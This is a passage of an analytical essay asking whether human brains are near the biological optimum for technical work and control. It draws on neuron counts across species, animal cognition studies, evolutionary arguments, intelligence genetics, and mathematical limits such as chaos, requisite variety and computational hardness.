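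In 2013 Herculano-Houzel expected people to have more neurons than any other animal, and suggested that this alone might explain our abilities. A year later she and her colleagues counted three times as many neurons in the elephant brain as in the human brain. They pointed instead to neurons in the cortex, where people have about three times as many as elephants. They may well be right, but the elephant data aren't an independent test of this narrower hypothesis, because they narrowed it to fit those data.

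Whales are a better test, but their neuron counts are uncertain. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues had argued that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being cleverer. They withdrew this argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), after a new count in a minke whale by Herculano-Houzel's own group suggested that the older whale figures may be far too high. They still regard neuron counts as a noisy guide to ability. For example, a link between neurons and performance was supported by guppies bred for larger brains, but a study of laboratory mice did not find it.

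### Why neurons are cheaper for primates

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the average neuron gets larger along with its branches. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. If $M$ is the brain's weight and $N$ its number of neurons, these figures correspond to

$$M\propto N^{1.55}\ \text{in rodents}\qquad\text{and}\qquad M\propto N^{1.0}\ \text{in primates.}$$

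A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kg would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the number in a human brain. According to Scientific American, a rodent would need a 45 kg brain to hold 100 billion neurons.

Larger primate brains also limit their wiring by connecting a smaller share of their neurons over long distances. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, when the number of neurons in a primate cortex doubles, the number that connect through the white matter increases by only about 79%. White matter grows by a factor of about 2.2, and the average thickness of its fibres hardly changes. Cochrane and colleagues assumed that a larger brain would use its extra volume for thicker fibres, but primate brains haven't grown that way.

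By these rules, the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Our ancestors' brains seem to have improved largely by getting bigger, and the primate data show no sign that the gain in neurons was slowing by the time brains reached human size. This is weak evidence against the idea that we are at a peak. But the human brain is the largest in these data, as it was in Hofman's. Elephants and some whales have brains larger than the size at which Hofman's primate equation peaks, but neurons are much more sparsely packed in their cortex.

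### Crows and parrots

Crows make tools and can plan ahead, with brains the size of a walnut. A likely reason is that their brains contain many neurons for their weight. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted the neurons of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight.

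Parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, a parrot has about 160 neurons in its pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex, for every 100 in its cerebellum, while a mammal has 26. The University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* suggests that flight favoured light brains and so led birds to evolve a more efficient way of building a clever brain.

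Ströckens and colleagues compared three crow species with the ostrich, which has the largest brain of any bird but isn't known for being clever. Each half of the ostrich's forebrain weighs 8.2 grams and holds 282 million neurons, while each half of a crow's weighs about 2.5 grams and holds more than 350 million. In the areas that combine information from different senses, the crows had about twice as many neurons as the ostriches. In the pallium as a whole, only one of the three species, the rook, clearly had more neurons than the ostrich. So the location of neurons probably matters as well as their number.

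The birds' lead over humans in neuron density is partly due to their smaller brains, since small brains generally pack their neurons more densely than large ones. The crow figures work out at about 140,000 neurons per milligram, compared with about 21,000 in the grey matter of the human cortex, but a mouse's cortex has up to 122,000. It is fairer to compare brains of equal weight, and Olkowicz and colleagues found that birds had twice as many neurons in that comparison.

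Even that factor of two depends on how the birds are grouped. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) analysed 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. In its best-fitting model, monkeys and apes have the same relationship between neuron number and brain weight as a large group of land birds. That group includes hawks, owls and falcons as well as parrots and songbirds, which may be why the birds' advantage disappears. If this grouping is right, people share the densest neuron packing rule found in any land vertebrate, but if parrots and songbirds should be modelled separately, we have half as many neurons as their rule would predict for our brain weight.

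The birds show that evolution can pack neurons more tightly than it has in primates, at least in small brains. This is consistent with Laughlin's result about noise, which concerns how thin a single axon can be. A brain can stay within that limit and still have smaller cell bodies and shorter branches.

A human-sized brain with twice as many neurons for its weight as ours would have 172 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that rodent and primate brains use 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, so such a brain would need about 1,030 kilocalories a day instead of 516. It might need much less if its neurons were like those of pigeons, which von Eugen and colleagues reported use unusually little glucose in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (2022).

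The difficulty is more likely to be the wiring. A crow's forebrain weighs about 5 grams and a human cortex more than 200 times as much, so signals have much further to travel in the larger brain. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack the type of neuron that sends long fibres across the mammalian cortex, and so need more neurons for the same computation. However, *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) describes the overall pattern of connections in a pigeon's forebrain as similar to that of monkeys and cats. No known brain with a bird's design is close to human size, so the twofold gain, though established in small brains, is only a possibility for large ones.

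A bird's brain may also be too different from ours to count as a variation on it. *NSF Workshop Report* describes a crow's forebrain as a set of dense clusters, whereas the human cortex is layered. Evolution would probably have to rebuild a primate brain from early development onwards to copy the crow's arrangement. Birds are therefore only weak evidence about the biological optimum.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

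We can't infer what an animal can do from its neuron count. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reports the best-known case of an animal outscoring people on a memory test. Chimpanzees at Kyoto University had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly in random places before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the ascending order of the hidden numerals. Five squares can be touched in 120 orders, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

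Ayumu, a five-year-old male chimpanzee, got about 80% of trials right whether the numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. Nine university students matched him at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40% at 210, which is too short for the eyes to scan the screen. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the students, so his advantage wasn't shared by chimpanzees in general.

Ayumu had also had far more practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the 210-millisecond version until they were as accurate as he was. *Do chimpanzees have better spatial working memory than humans?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) also found that people who practised could match him. The samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that some human brains can do what Ayumu's does.

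A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, yet with practice the two reach about the same level. The extra 58 billion neurons seem to add very little to the ability to take in a handful of symbols at a glance. If practice can double people's accuracy, most people perform well below what their brains allow, so untrained volunteers are a poor guide to the bounded optimum. Ayumu's skill could help an operator who had to read five gauges in a fifth of a second, but keeping the gauges visible for longer would be simpler.

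### Apes, ravens and small children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made a much broader comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as it moved between hiding places, picking the larger of two quantities, and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included copying a solution that someone had demonstrated and using a person's gaze or gestures to find something.

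| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% correct | 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68% correct | 33–36% correct |
| Orangutans | 59% correct | 33–36% correct |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from each other, and that these skills give children access to all of their culture's knowledge. If so, the difference between an engineer and an ape may begin with the ability to learn from others. Children of two and a half already have nearly all the neurons they will ever have, but they reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do. The extra neurons humans have evidently improve physical reasoning only after years of growth and learning.

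The social result is less secure than the physical one because the partner in the social tasks was always human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The physical result has a different weakness, because it describes human ability only at its start. Adults would have beaten both groups easily, and the ability to run a chemical plant develops much later.

Ravens make the results even harder to interpret. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that by four months of age, ravens taking an adapted version of the same tests performed much like adult apes on the quantity, cause-and-effect and social tasks. A raven's brain has only a small fraction of an ape's neurons. Either those neurons are unusually well organised or the tests are too easy to show what a larger brain adds.

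Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, blame the long-running disputes about which species can do what on vague concepts borrowed from everyday talk about human minds. This vagueness may be a deeper problem for all such tests, because a raven and an ape can both pass a test of "causality" through different mental processes that their scores don't distinguish.

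### Similar circuits in distant species

The comparisons so far give some reason to think that neurons could do better, but Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, has argued the opposite. He told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look nothing alike, but that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and the memory of events all have "the same basic arrangement". The article infers that when evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solution, the solution has probably matured and has little room left for improvement.

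The inference works only if the circuits arose separately, because similar circuits inherited from a common ancestor show merely that evolution never replaced them. Roth (2015), in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence*, holds that complex brains have evolved independently several to many times, among insects, molluscs, fish, birds and mammals. His claim has good support for birds and mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports on studies that provide the best evidence yet that these two groups developed their circuits for intelligence independently and still ended up with surprisingly similar ones. The octopus is a less clear case, since *Cephalopod Brains* uses the term "deep homology", which means a resemblance due to shared ancestry.

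Separate origins still wouldn't prove that the design is the best possible. All these animals build their circuits from the same kind of cell, and every intermediate version had to keep the animal alive. In Scientific American, the biologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolution under these constraints to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Separate lineages with the same constraints might well evolve similar brains, and those brains might all be poorly designed.

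Kverková and colleagues found only four major changes in how neuron numbers scale in more than 300 million years: one in the ancestors of birds, one in the ancestors of mammals, one in the land birds, and one in monkeys and apes. Between these changes, the scaling rules stayed the same for tens of millions of years or longer, as they would in a mature design. Yet each change greatly increased the number of neurons an animal could have, and birds and mammals now have about 20 times as many as a reptile of the same weight. By this rough test, long stability was a poor sign of maturity on at least four occasions.

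Roth could reply that these changes affected the number of neurons in a brain but not the layout of its circuits. That seems right, and it makes his argument more plausible but less useful as evidence that people are near the optimum. Evolution may have found an excellent basic circuit long ago, but a brain with more of these circuits, or a better division of labour among them, could still be much better. The list of shared circuits also covers seeing, smelling, finding the way and remembering events, but not diagnosing technical faults such as a cracked turbine blade.

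### Technology in one species

Carlsmith takes the gap between people and other animals as a sign that much greater abilities are possible. A chimpanzee has perhaps a third as many neurons as a person. If tripling the number of neurons made the difference between stripping leaves from a twig to make a tool and running a power station, tripling it again might make an equally large difference.

Only one living species has high technology, so comparing living species can't reliably show how technological ability depends on the number of neurons. Our extinct relatives also cast doubt on a simple relationship. Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Jon Kaas estimated from skull sizes that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76–90 billion neurons, which is within the modern human range. Neither species developed high technology, and *Homo sapiens* lacked it for nearly all of its history, with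 brains about as large as today's. Most of the rise from stone tools to power stations happened with no known increase in neurons, as people added to what earlier generations had learned. The gap in ability between a chimpanzee and an engineer therefore includes the effect of this accumulated knowledge, and comparing their brains can't separate that effect from the effect of brain differences.

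## What evolution selected for, and how much people differ

Natural selection spreads inherited traits that help an animal survive and reproduce. Nearly all of human evolution took place before there were any machines, so being able to design a turbine did not help our ancestors have more children. Even a brain very well adapted to survival and reproduction could therefore be far from the biological optimum for engineering.

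### Old abilities and new ones

Korteling and colleagues argue that, over many millions of years, selection improved the networks that animals use to find food, move about and recognise patterns. They add that abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old and relies on circuits that evolved for those older tasks. They therefore expect calculation and logic to be among the things people do worst.

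Korteling and colleagues give lateral inhibition as an example of an unsuitable circuit. An active neuron suppresses its neighbours, which exaggerates differences in brightness and makes edges easier to see. Someone weighing up evidence needs accurate weights rather than exaggerated contrasts, so they blame such mechanisms for many common errors of judgement. That is plausible, but it would take many more steps to explain how neurons that sharpen edges lead a manager to ignore bad news.

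The roboticist Hans Moravec described a related pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers of the time played draughts well, but engineers could hardly give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that people see and move effortlessly because these skills evolved over such a long time, so we don't notice how hard they are. Tying a shoelace involves millions of signals from the eyes, muscles and tendons, yet it feels easier than multiplying 4,738 by 6,912. The paradox suggests that arithmetic feels hard because our brains are badly suited to it. It is only a rough guide, though, since a skill may also be hard to automate because engineers haven't yet found a good method.

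The weakest step in the argument is the date of 100,000 years. Apes and ravens can also solve simple physical problems, so some of the reasoning an engineer uses is probably far older. Recent skills can also rely on older ones. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that reading largely uses the brain's machinery for speech, which makes us better at it than its short history would suggest. They are less optimistic about our ability with numbers, because hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten.

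### Near-ideal perception

If long selection produces good performance, people should do well at perception, and in some experiments they come close to the best possible. In the best-known example, which Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published in 2002, volunteers judged the height of a simulated ridge that they could both see and feel.

Suppose someone's estimates by eye have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 3 mm, and those by touch have one of 4 mm. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error. Sight gets a weight of 16/25 and touch 9/25, and the combined error is

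$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{3^2\times4^2}{3^2+4^2}}=2.4\ \text{mm}.$$

Ernst and Banks first measured how precisely people judged by sight alone and by touch alone, then predicted how they would combine the two. When the experimenters made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, by about the amount the formula requires. Their combined judgements were also about as precise as predicted. This shows that people use noisy signals very well, but better eyes or fingertips would still have given them better signals.

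Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison objected in 2018 that such results make human perception look better than it is. They reviewed many perceptual tasks in which people fall short of the ideal. When one answer is much more likely to be right, people favour it, but usually not enough. People are also often more or less confident than their accuracy justifies. More fundamentally, Rahnev and Denison argued that researchers can calculate the ideal only by assuming what noise, expectations and penalties for error a person faces, and that almost any behaviour looks ideal under some set of assumptions. This objection applies less to Ernst and Banks than to most studies, because they measured the noise separately. But an operator deciding whether a flickering gauge means trouble faces a task more like those people do badly.

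### The first species to build a civilization

Bostrom doubts that human brains are near the optimum for another reason. He thinks humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*).

According to *How intelligent are we?*, a post on the blog Technically Exists, brains took about 5 million years to evolve from something like a chimpanzee's to ours, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If the improvement was steady, about a quarter of 1% of it has happened since farming began. At that rate, a species that became just clever enough for civilization would build one long before evolution could make it noticeably cleverer, so its intelligence would still be near the minimum needed for civilization.

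But the time should be counted from when people became *able* to build a civilization, which may have been long before they built one. Human brains reached about their present size long before farming, which then began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the last ice age. This suggests that people had been capable of it for some time but lacked something else, such as a suitable climate or enough accumulated knowledge. Selection could have kept raising intelligence in the meantime, if greater intelligence helped people survive and reproduce.

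Evolution since the start of farming hasn't been negligible either. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed nearly 16,000 ancient genomes and found that selection had acted on hundreds of genes over the last 10,000 years, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*.

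An earlier version of the study, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise*, reports that a genetic score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in that time. It also reports that variants now associated with higher intelligence-test scores and more schooling became more common. According to Stewart-Williams in *Recent human evolution in Europe*, the published version includes this result too. Nobody knows what these variants did for Bronze Age farmers, who had no intelligence tests or schools. The result covers only one region of the world, but it shows that 10,000 years is long enough for selection to shift a trait that depends on many genes.

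Even weak selection adds up over many generations. Suppose the parents in each generation are on average a hundredth of a standard deviation cleverer than their generation as a whole, and their children inherit half of this advantage. Over the 480 generations since farming began, the average would rise by 2.4 standard deviations. Selection may not have been nearly that consistent, and it can reverse. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that people with higher IQ scores now have fewer children in many societies.

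Human brains could be near the minimum ability needed to start a civilization and still be near the maximum. Suppose starting a civilization takes 100 units of ability and the best possible brain made of neurons reaches 105. The first species to start one would be barely clever enough and also close to the biological optimum. Technically Exists calls it unlikely that the minimum for civilization is also the most that the laws of physics allow. That seems right for the physical optimum, but showing that humans are far below the biological one would take separate evidence that neurons can do much better.

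### Costs of a better memory or longer attention

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that if a better memory or stronger concentration were simply an advantage, people should have evolved it already, so it probably has drawbacks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?*, Hills gives the example of drugs such as Ritalin, which often help people whose attention is poor but can make others perform worse. Stronger concentration may not help a driver, who has to keep shifting attention to whatever matters at that moment. A powerful memory can also cause problems, as it does for people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man with a seemingly limitless memory who found faces hard to recognise because he noticed every change of expression.

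A small calculation shows why more concentration isn't always better. Suppose an inspector checks a row of machines with ten small faults each. The obvious faults turn up first, so that after $t$ minutes at a machine she has found a share $1-e^{-t/5}$ of them. Walking to the next machine takes two minutes. She then finds

$$R(t)=600\,\frac{1-e^{-t/5}}{t+2}$$

faults per hour. If she leaves each machine after one minute, she finds 36 an hour, and if she stays for ten, she finds 43. The best time to leave is after 3.9 minutes, which gives her 55. A drug that made her stay longer than that would reduce her output.

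But if she could spot faults twice as fast, the best rate would rise to 84 an hour. Persistence is a setting that works best at an intermediate value, whereas speed at spotting faults is a capacity, and more of it helps. The evidence from attention drugs is mostly about settings. It gives some reason to believe that evolution set attention at a sensible level, at least for people without attention problems, but we can learn little from it about how much more capacity a brain could have.

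Hills goes further and thinks a "supermind" that is better at everything will probably never exist. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others, and that savants, who are brilliant at one thing and poor at much else, are rare.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because abilities could rise together across people even if every brain has to trade one against another. Some people may have healthier brains overall, just as richer households often have both a bigger house and a bigger car, although every household has to divide its money between the two. The essay argues more convincingly that evolution was balancing reasoning against social skill, among other things, since a likeable person in a group can benefit from other people's intelligence without having much of their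 own. A balance that was good for living in a band of hunter-gatherers may not be good for running a refinery.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg use the same question to test proposals for improving people. If the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They call this the *evolutionary optimality challenge* and accept three kinds of answer.

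Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. A larger brain needed food that our ancestors often didn't have, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so some extra growth might be worth having, though that correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ability. People may also now benefit from being less easily distracted. A hunter-gatherer who ignored a rustle in the grass might die, but noticing every such sound makes it harder for an engineer to read a wiring diagram.

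People may also want traits that selection never favoured. If a talent for mathematics leads someone to have fewer children, selection will work against it, even if we want more mathematicians. Bostrom and Sandberg call this *value discordance*.

The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't produce the improvement, or hasn't yet. No animal can grow silicon chips, for example. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse, even if a large step would help. The appendix may be an example, since people might be better off without one, but a slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become infected. Even helpful mutations spread slowly. If carriers of a mutation have $1+s$ times as many children as other people, it takes about $9.2/s$ generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to half. Bostrom and Sandberg give figures of 92 generations for an advantage of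 10%, and 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, for one of 0.1%. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it works only in people who inherit it from both parents, but a recessive mutation would take about a thousand times longer.

They treat the challenge as a warning as well as an opportunity. When nobody can explain why evolution didn't produce an improvement, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. This is a good reason to distrust a pill that is supposed to make everyone cleverer. It is a much weaker reason to think that people are near the optimum for technology, because all three answers apply to engineering: the conditions are new, evolution didn't select for engineering skill, and some of the best materials for it were never available to living cells.

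### What differences between people show

Carlsmith's argument from how much people vary in ability is attractive, because if nearly identical brains can perform so differently, a few changes might take us far beyond the cleverest person alive.

Grace (2015) explains in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* why this doesn't follow. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars built to one design. Some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. Repairing a slow car is easy, but it won't make the car faster than the design allows. If people differ mainly because they carry different numbers of harmful mutations, the cleverest people may just have fewer faults, and the range of human ability is weak evidence about whether a better design exists.

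Genes account for some of the differences in intelligence between people. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with siblings or fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) gives IQ correlations of 0.82 for identical twins raised together and 0.47 for ordinary siblings raised together. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.70. In six groups of twins from four countries, the same method gives estimates from 0.42 to 0.70. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026) puts the additive genetic share at 0.66 for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

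Heritability doesn't limit how much everyone can improve together. Raw scores on intelligence tests rose by as much as 30 points, or two standard deviations, over about a century, far too fast for genes to explain. Hsu attributes the rise largely to better nutrition and schooling. James Flynn, for whom the effect is named, says that people improved a great deal at some skills, such as solving abstract problems on the spot, and hardly at all at others. People in 1900 were well below what their brains allowed in the skills that improved, and people today may be too.

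Extra ability also keeps helping at the very top. Hsu describes a study that followed people into middle age after they scored in the top 1% on tests at about age 13. Those who had scored at the level of one in 10,000 were clearly more likely to earn an advanced degree or a patent than those who had barely made the top 1%. A patent doesn't prove that someone is a good engineer, and high scorers may have had better opportunities. Still, if most gifted people were already close to the ceiling on technical work, the differences between them would probably matter less.

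### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu thinks the genes people already carry could produce someone far more intelligent than any genius in history. He assumes that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and that their effects add up.

The calculation is short. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, so 10,000 variable places give 20,000 chances to inherit an unfavourable version. Let $N$ be the number of places and $q$ the frequency of the unfavourable version, and let all the variants be independent and have equal effects. The average person has $2Nq$ unfavourable copies, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2Nq(1-q)}$. Someone with none at all would therefore be

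$$\frac{2Nq}{\sqrt{2Nq(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{2Nq}{1-q}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. If both versions are equally common, this is $\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or about 141. Hsu uses a rougher formula and gets about 100. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom he takes as his example of genius, would be at about six.

The answer depends heavily on how common the unfavourable versions are:

| Frequency of unfavourable version | Average copies per person | Standard deviation in copies | Maximum above the mean |
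|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 71 | 141 standard deviations |
| 10% | 2,000 | 42 | 47 |
| 1% | 200 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the last row, about sixteen of the world's 8 billion people would already have no unfavourable copies. This is an extreme form of Grace's suggestion, in which the best human brains already work as well as their design allows. Hsu argues that the unfavourable versions are mostly uncommon, and his estimated frequency of 10–20% implies a maximum of 47 to 71 standard deviations above average. Sequences and Consequences' *Is missing heritability actually missing?* explains that a variant stays as rare as 0.1–0.5% only if selection against it is quite strong, so the last row would require variants at thousands of places in the genome to harm survival or reproduction.

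The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu estimated it by measuring how much the number of genetic differences between people increased with the gap between their scores. He found about 40 extra differences per standard deviation, but the random error was 50–100.

A bigger problem is that nobody has observed the effects adding up outside the normal human range. Hsu cites good evidence that they roughly add up within it. But suppose that someone whom the additive model places at $x$ standard deviations really scores

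$$y=10\left(1-e^{-x/10}\right).$$

At $x=3$ this gives 2.6, and at $x=-3$ it gives −3.5. The curve stays within half a standard deviation of a straight line for almost everyone alive, so the difference would be hard to detect from ordinary test scores. Yet at $x=141$ the true score is only 10. The blog Slate Star Codex similarly argues that either thousands of tiny effects really do add up independently, in which case the right genes could give someone an IQ of about 2,500, or the simple model is wrong.

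Hsu supports his extrapolation with examples from breeding. After more than 100 generations of breeding, the maize strains with the highest and lowest oil content differed by 32 of the original standard deviations. Neither strain had moved that far from the starting point, but the gap was still well beyond the original range. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay nearly one a day. But an egg takes about a day to form, so breeders can't extrapolate to ten a day. Brains also have limits on wiring and noise, whichever genetic variants they carry, and a variant that raises test scores might damage health in ways that matter only when many such variants are combined.

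It isn't clear what such a score would mean. Hsu says in Nautilus that 100 standard deviations would be more than 1,000 IQ points, and concedes that IQ may have no meaning in that range. IQ ranks people against each other and can't be converted into practical results such as megawatts saved or faults found. So the calculation can't locate the biological optimum. But it does make it likely that, unless nearly all the relevant variants are very rare, some combination of existing human genes would outperform anyone who has lived, because there are far too many combinations for chance to have produced the best one.

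### What genetic prediction can do

Hsu forecast in 2014 that researchers would be able to predict cognitive ability from DNA within about ten years, but would need data from roughly a million people. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a study of schooling in about 3 million people. Their genetic score explained 12–16% of the variation in how long people stayed in education. Even at 16%, the standard deviation among people with identical scores would be 92% of that in the whole population. The association also fell by about half once the researchers accounted for the parents' genetic scores, which suggests that part of it comes from the families people grow up in.

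That leaves a wide gap between what DNA can predict and the 0.66 that the 2026 twin analysis attributes to genes, although this compares different traits, schooling and fluid intelligence. Some of the gap may exist because the usual methods miss rare variants, and some because twin studies overstate the role of genes.

Researchers are still debating where to look for the causes. In 2025 Gargus and Haier proposed focusing on stretches of DNA that changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* calls this potentially valuable but questions its premise that the processes behind general intelligence are unique to humans. Until geneticists identify most of the variants and learn what each one does, they can't test whether the effects would keep adding up in a person far outside today's range.

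## Limits that would bind any controller, however intelligent

Someone a hundred standard deviations smarter than average still couldn't predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today. When the ceiling on performance at a task is low enough, people can be close to it even if far better minds are possible. We can work out some of these ceilings exactly with mathematics, but for others we have to compare people with the best machines available.

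### How far ahead anyone can predict

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its present state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error $\delta$. After a time $t$, the error in the forecast is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stays useful until its error reaches $\Delta$, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda t}=\Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

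$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.35 per day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3 °C. Measurements accurate to 0.1 °C then give a horizon of 9.8 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate give 29.7 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more days. To forecast 100 days ahead, meteorologists would need thermometers accurate to about $3\times10^{-15}$ degrees.

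The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that better measurement would never extend detailed forecasts much beyond two or three weeks. Other chaotic systems have far longer horizons, such as the inner planets, for which $1/\lambda$ is about 5 million years. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the laws of the system perfectly, so a more intelligent forecaster could still improve predictions by finding a better model.

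Chaos limits control much less than prediction, because a controller can keep measuring and correcting, and so only has to predict as far ahead as its reaction delay. Balancing a weight on top of a light rod isn't chaotic, but errors grow in the same way, with $\lambda=\sqrt{g/L}$ for a rod of length $L$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to react, the tilt of a one-metre rod grows by a factor of 1.9 in that time, which most people can learn to correct. The tilt of a 15 cm rod grows by a factor of five, and hardly anyone can balance it. If a machine reacts in 0.01 seconds, the short rod's tilt grows by only 8% before it responds. People balance the short rod much less well than is physically possible, but only because their nerves and muscles are slow.

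### Requisite variety and the good regulator

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the *law of requisite variety*. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to cancel out. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off keeps a room at 20 °C in cold and mild weather, but neither response works in a heatwave.

In Ashby's simplest case, two different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the controller responds to both in the same way. So with $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses, there must be at least $D/R$ different outcomes. With three kinds of weather and two responses, $D/R$ is 1.5, so there are at least two outcomes and the room can't always be at 20 °C. An air conditioner adds a third response, which makes a single outcome possible.

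Even a genius couldn't use the switch to cool the room, so when equipment offers few responses, an ordinary operator may do as well as anyone could. But the genius could install an air conditioner, so the law restricts the operator of a given system much more than its designer. With more elaborate equipment, the operator may be what limits the number of responses, because at Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second, a person can choose among only about 1,000 responses each second.

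Ashby and Roger Conant went further in 1970 with the *good regulator theorem*, which they summed up in the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, it could do at least as well by always using one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, using only one would be simpler. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed correspondence between states and responses as a model. The thermostat has one, since it always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

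The main criticism, which the AI researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, is that this is a much weaker kind of model than the title suggests. A thermostat can't predict how long a room will take to warm up or what will happen if someone opens a window. So the theorem doesn't prove that an operator must understand a plant to run it well. In principle, a list of what to do in every state would be enough, but a plant with 50 valves that are each either open or closed has about $10^{15}$ states, far too many to list. In practice, operators need a fuller model, one that lets them work out how to respond to a state nobody has seen before. The theorem doesn't address how good a model a human brain can hold.

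### What computational hardness rules out

An inspector who has to visit 20 valves and return to the first can choose among about $6\times10^{16}$ routes. A computer that checks a billion routes per second would need almost two years to check them all. In one year it could check every route for 19 valves, and a computer a thousand times as fast could do so for 22. As with chaos, an enormous increase in capacity seems to help very little.

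But nobody has to check every route. Mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved it is the shortest, by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Fast approximate methods usually come within about 2% of the shortest route, and people who draw a route by eye through ten or twenty points usually come within a few per cent. A perfect planner could save this inspector only a few minutes of walking. People are close to the task ceiling here, although the problem is famously hard.

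Walsh acknowledges that much of AI consists of finding good approximate answers to problems that are hard in the worst case, but he adds that approximation has limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well. Suppose an engineer has to set hundreds of switches to satisfy as many rules as possible, and each rule holds if at least one of three particular switches is in the right position. Tossing a coin for every switch satisfies seven eighths of the rules on average, because a rule fails only when all three of its switches are wrong. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share on every such problem, even when some setting satisfies all the rules. His proof assumes, as nearly all researchers believe, that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

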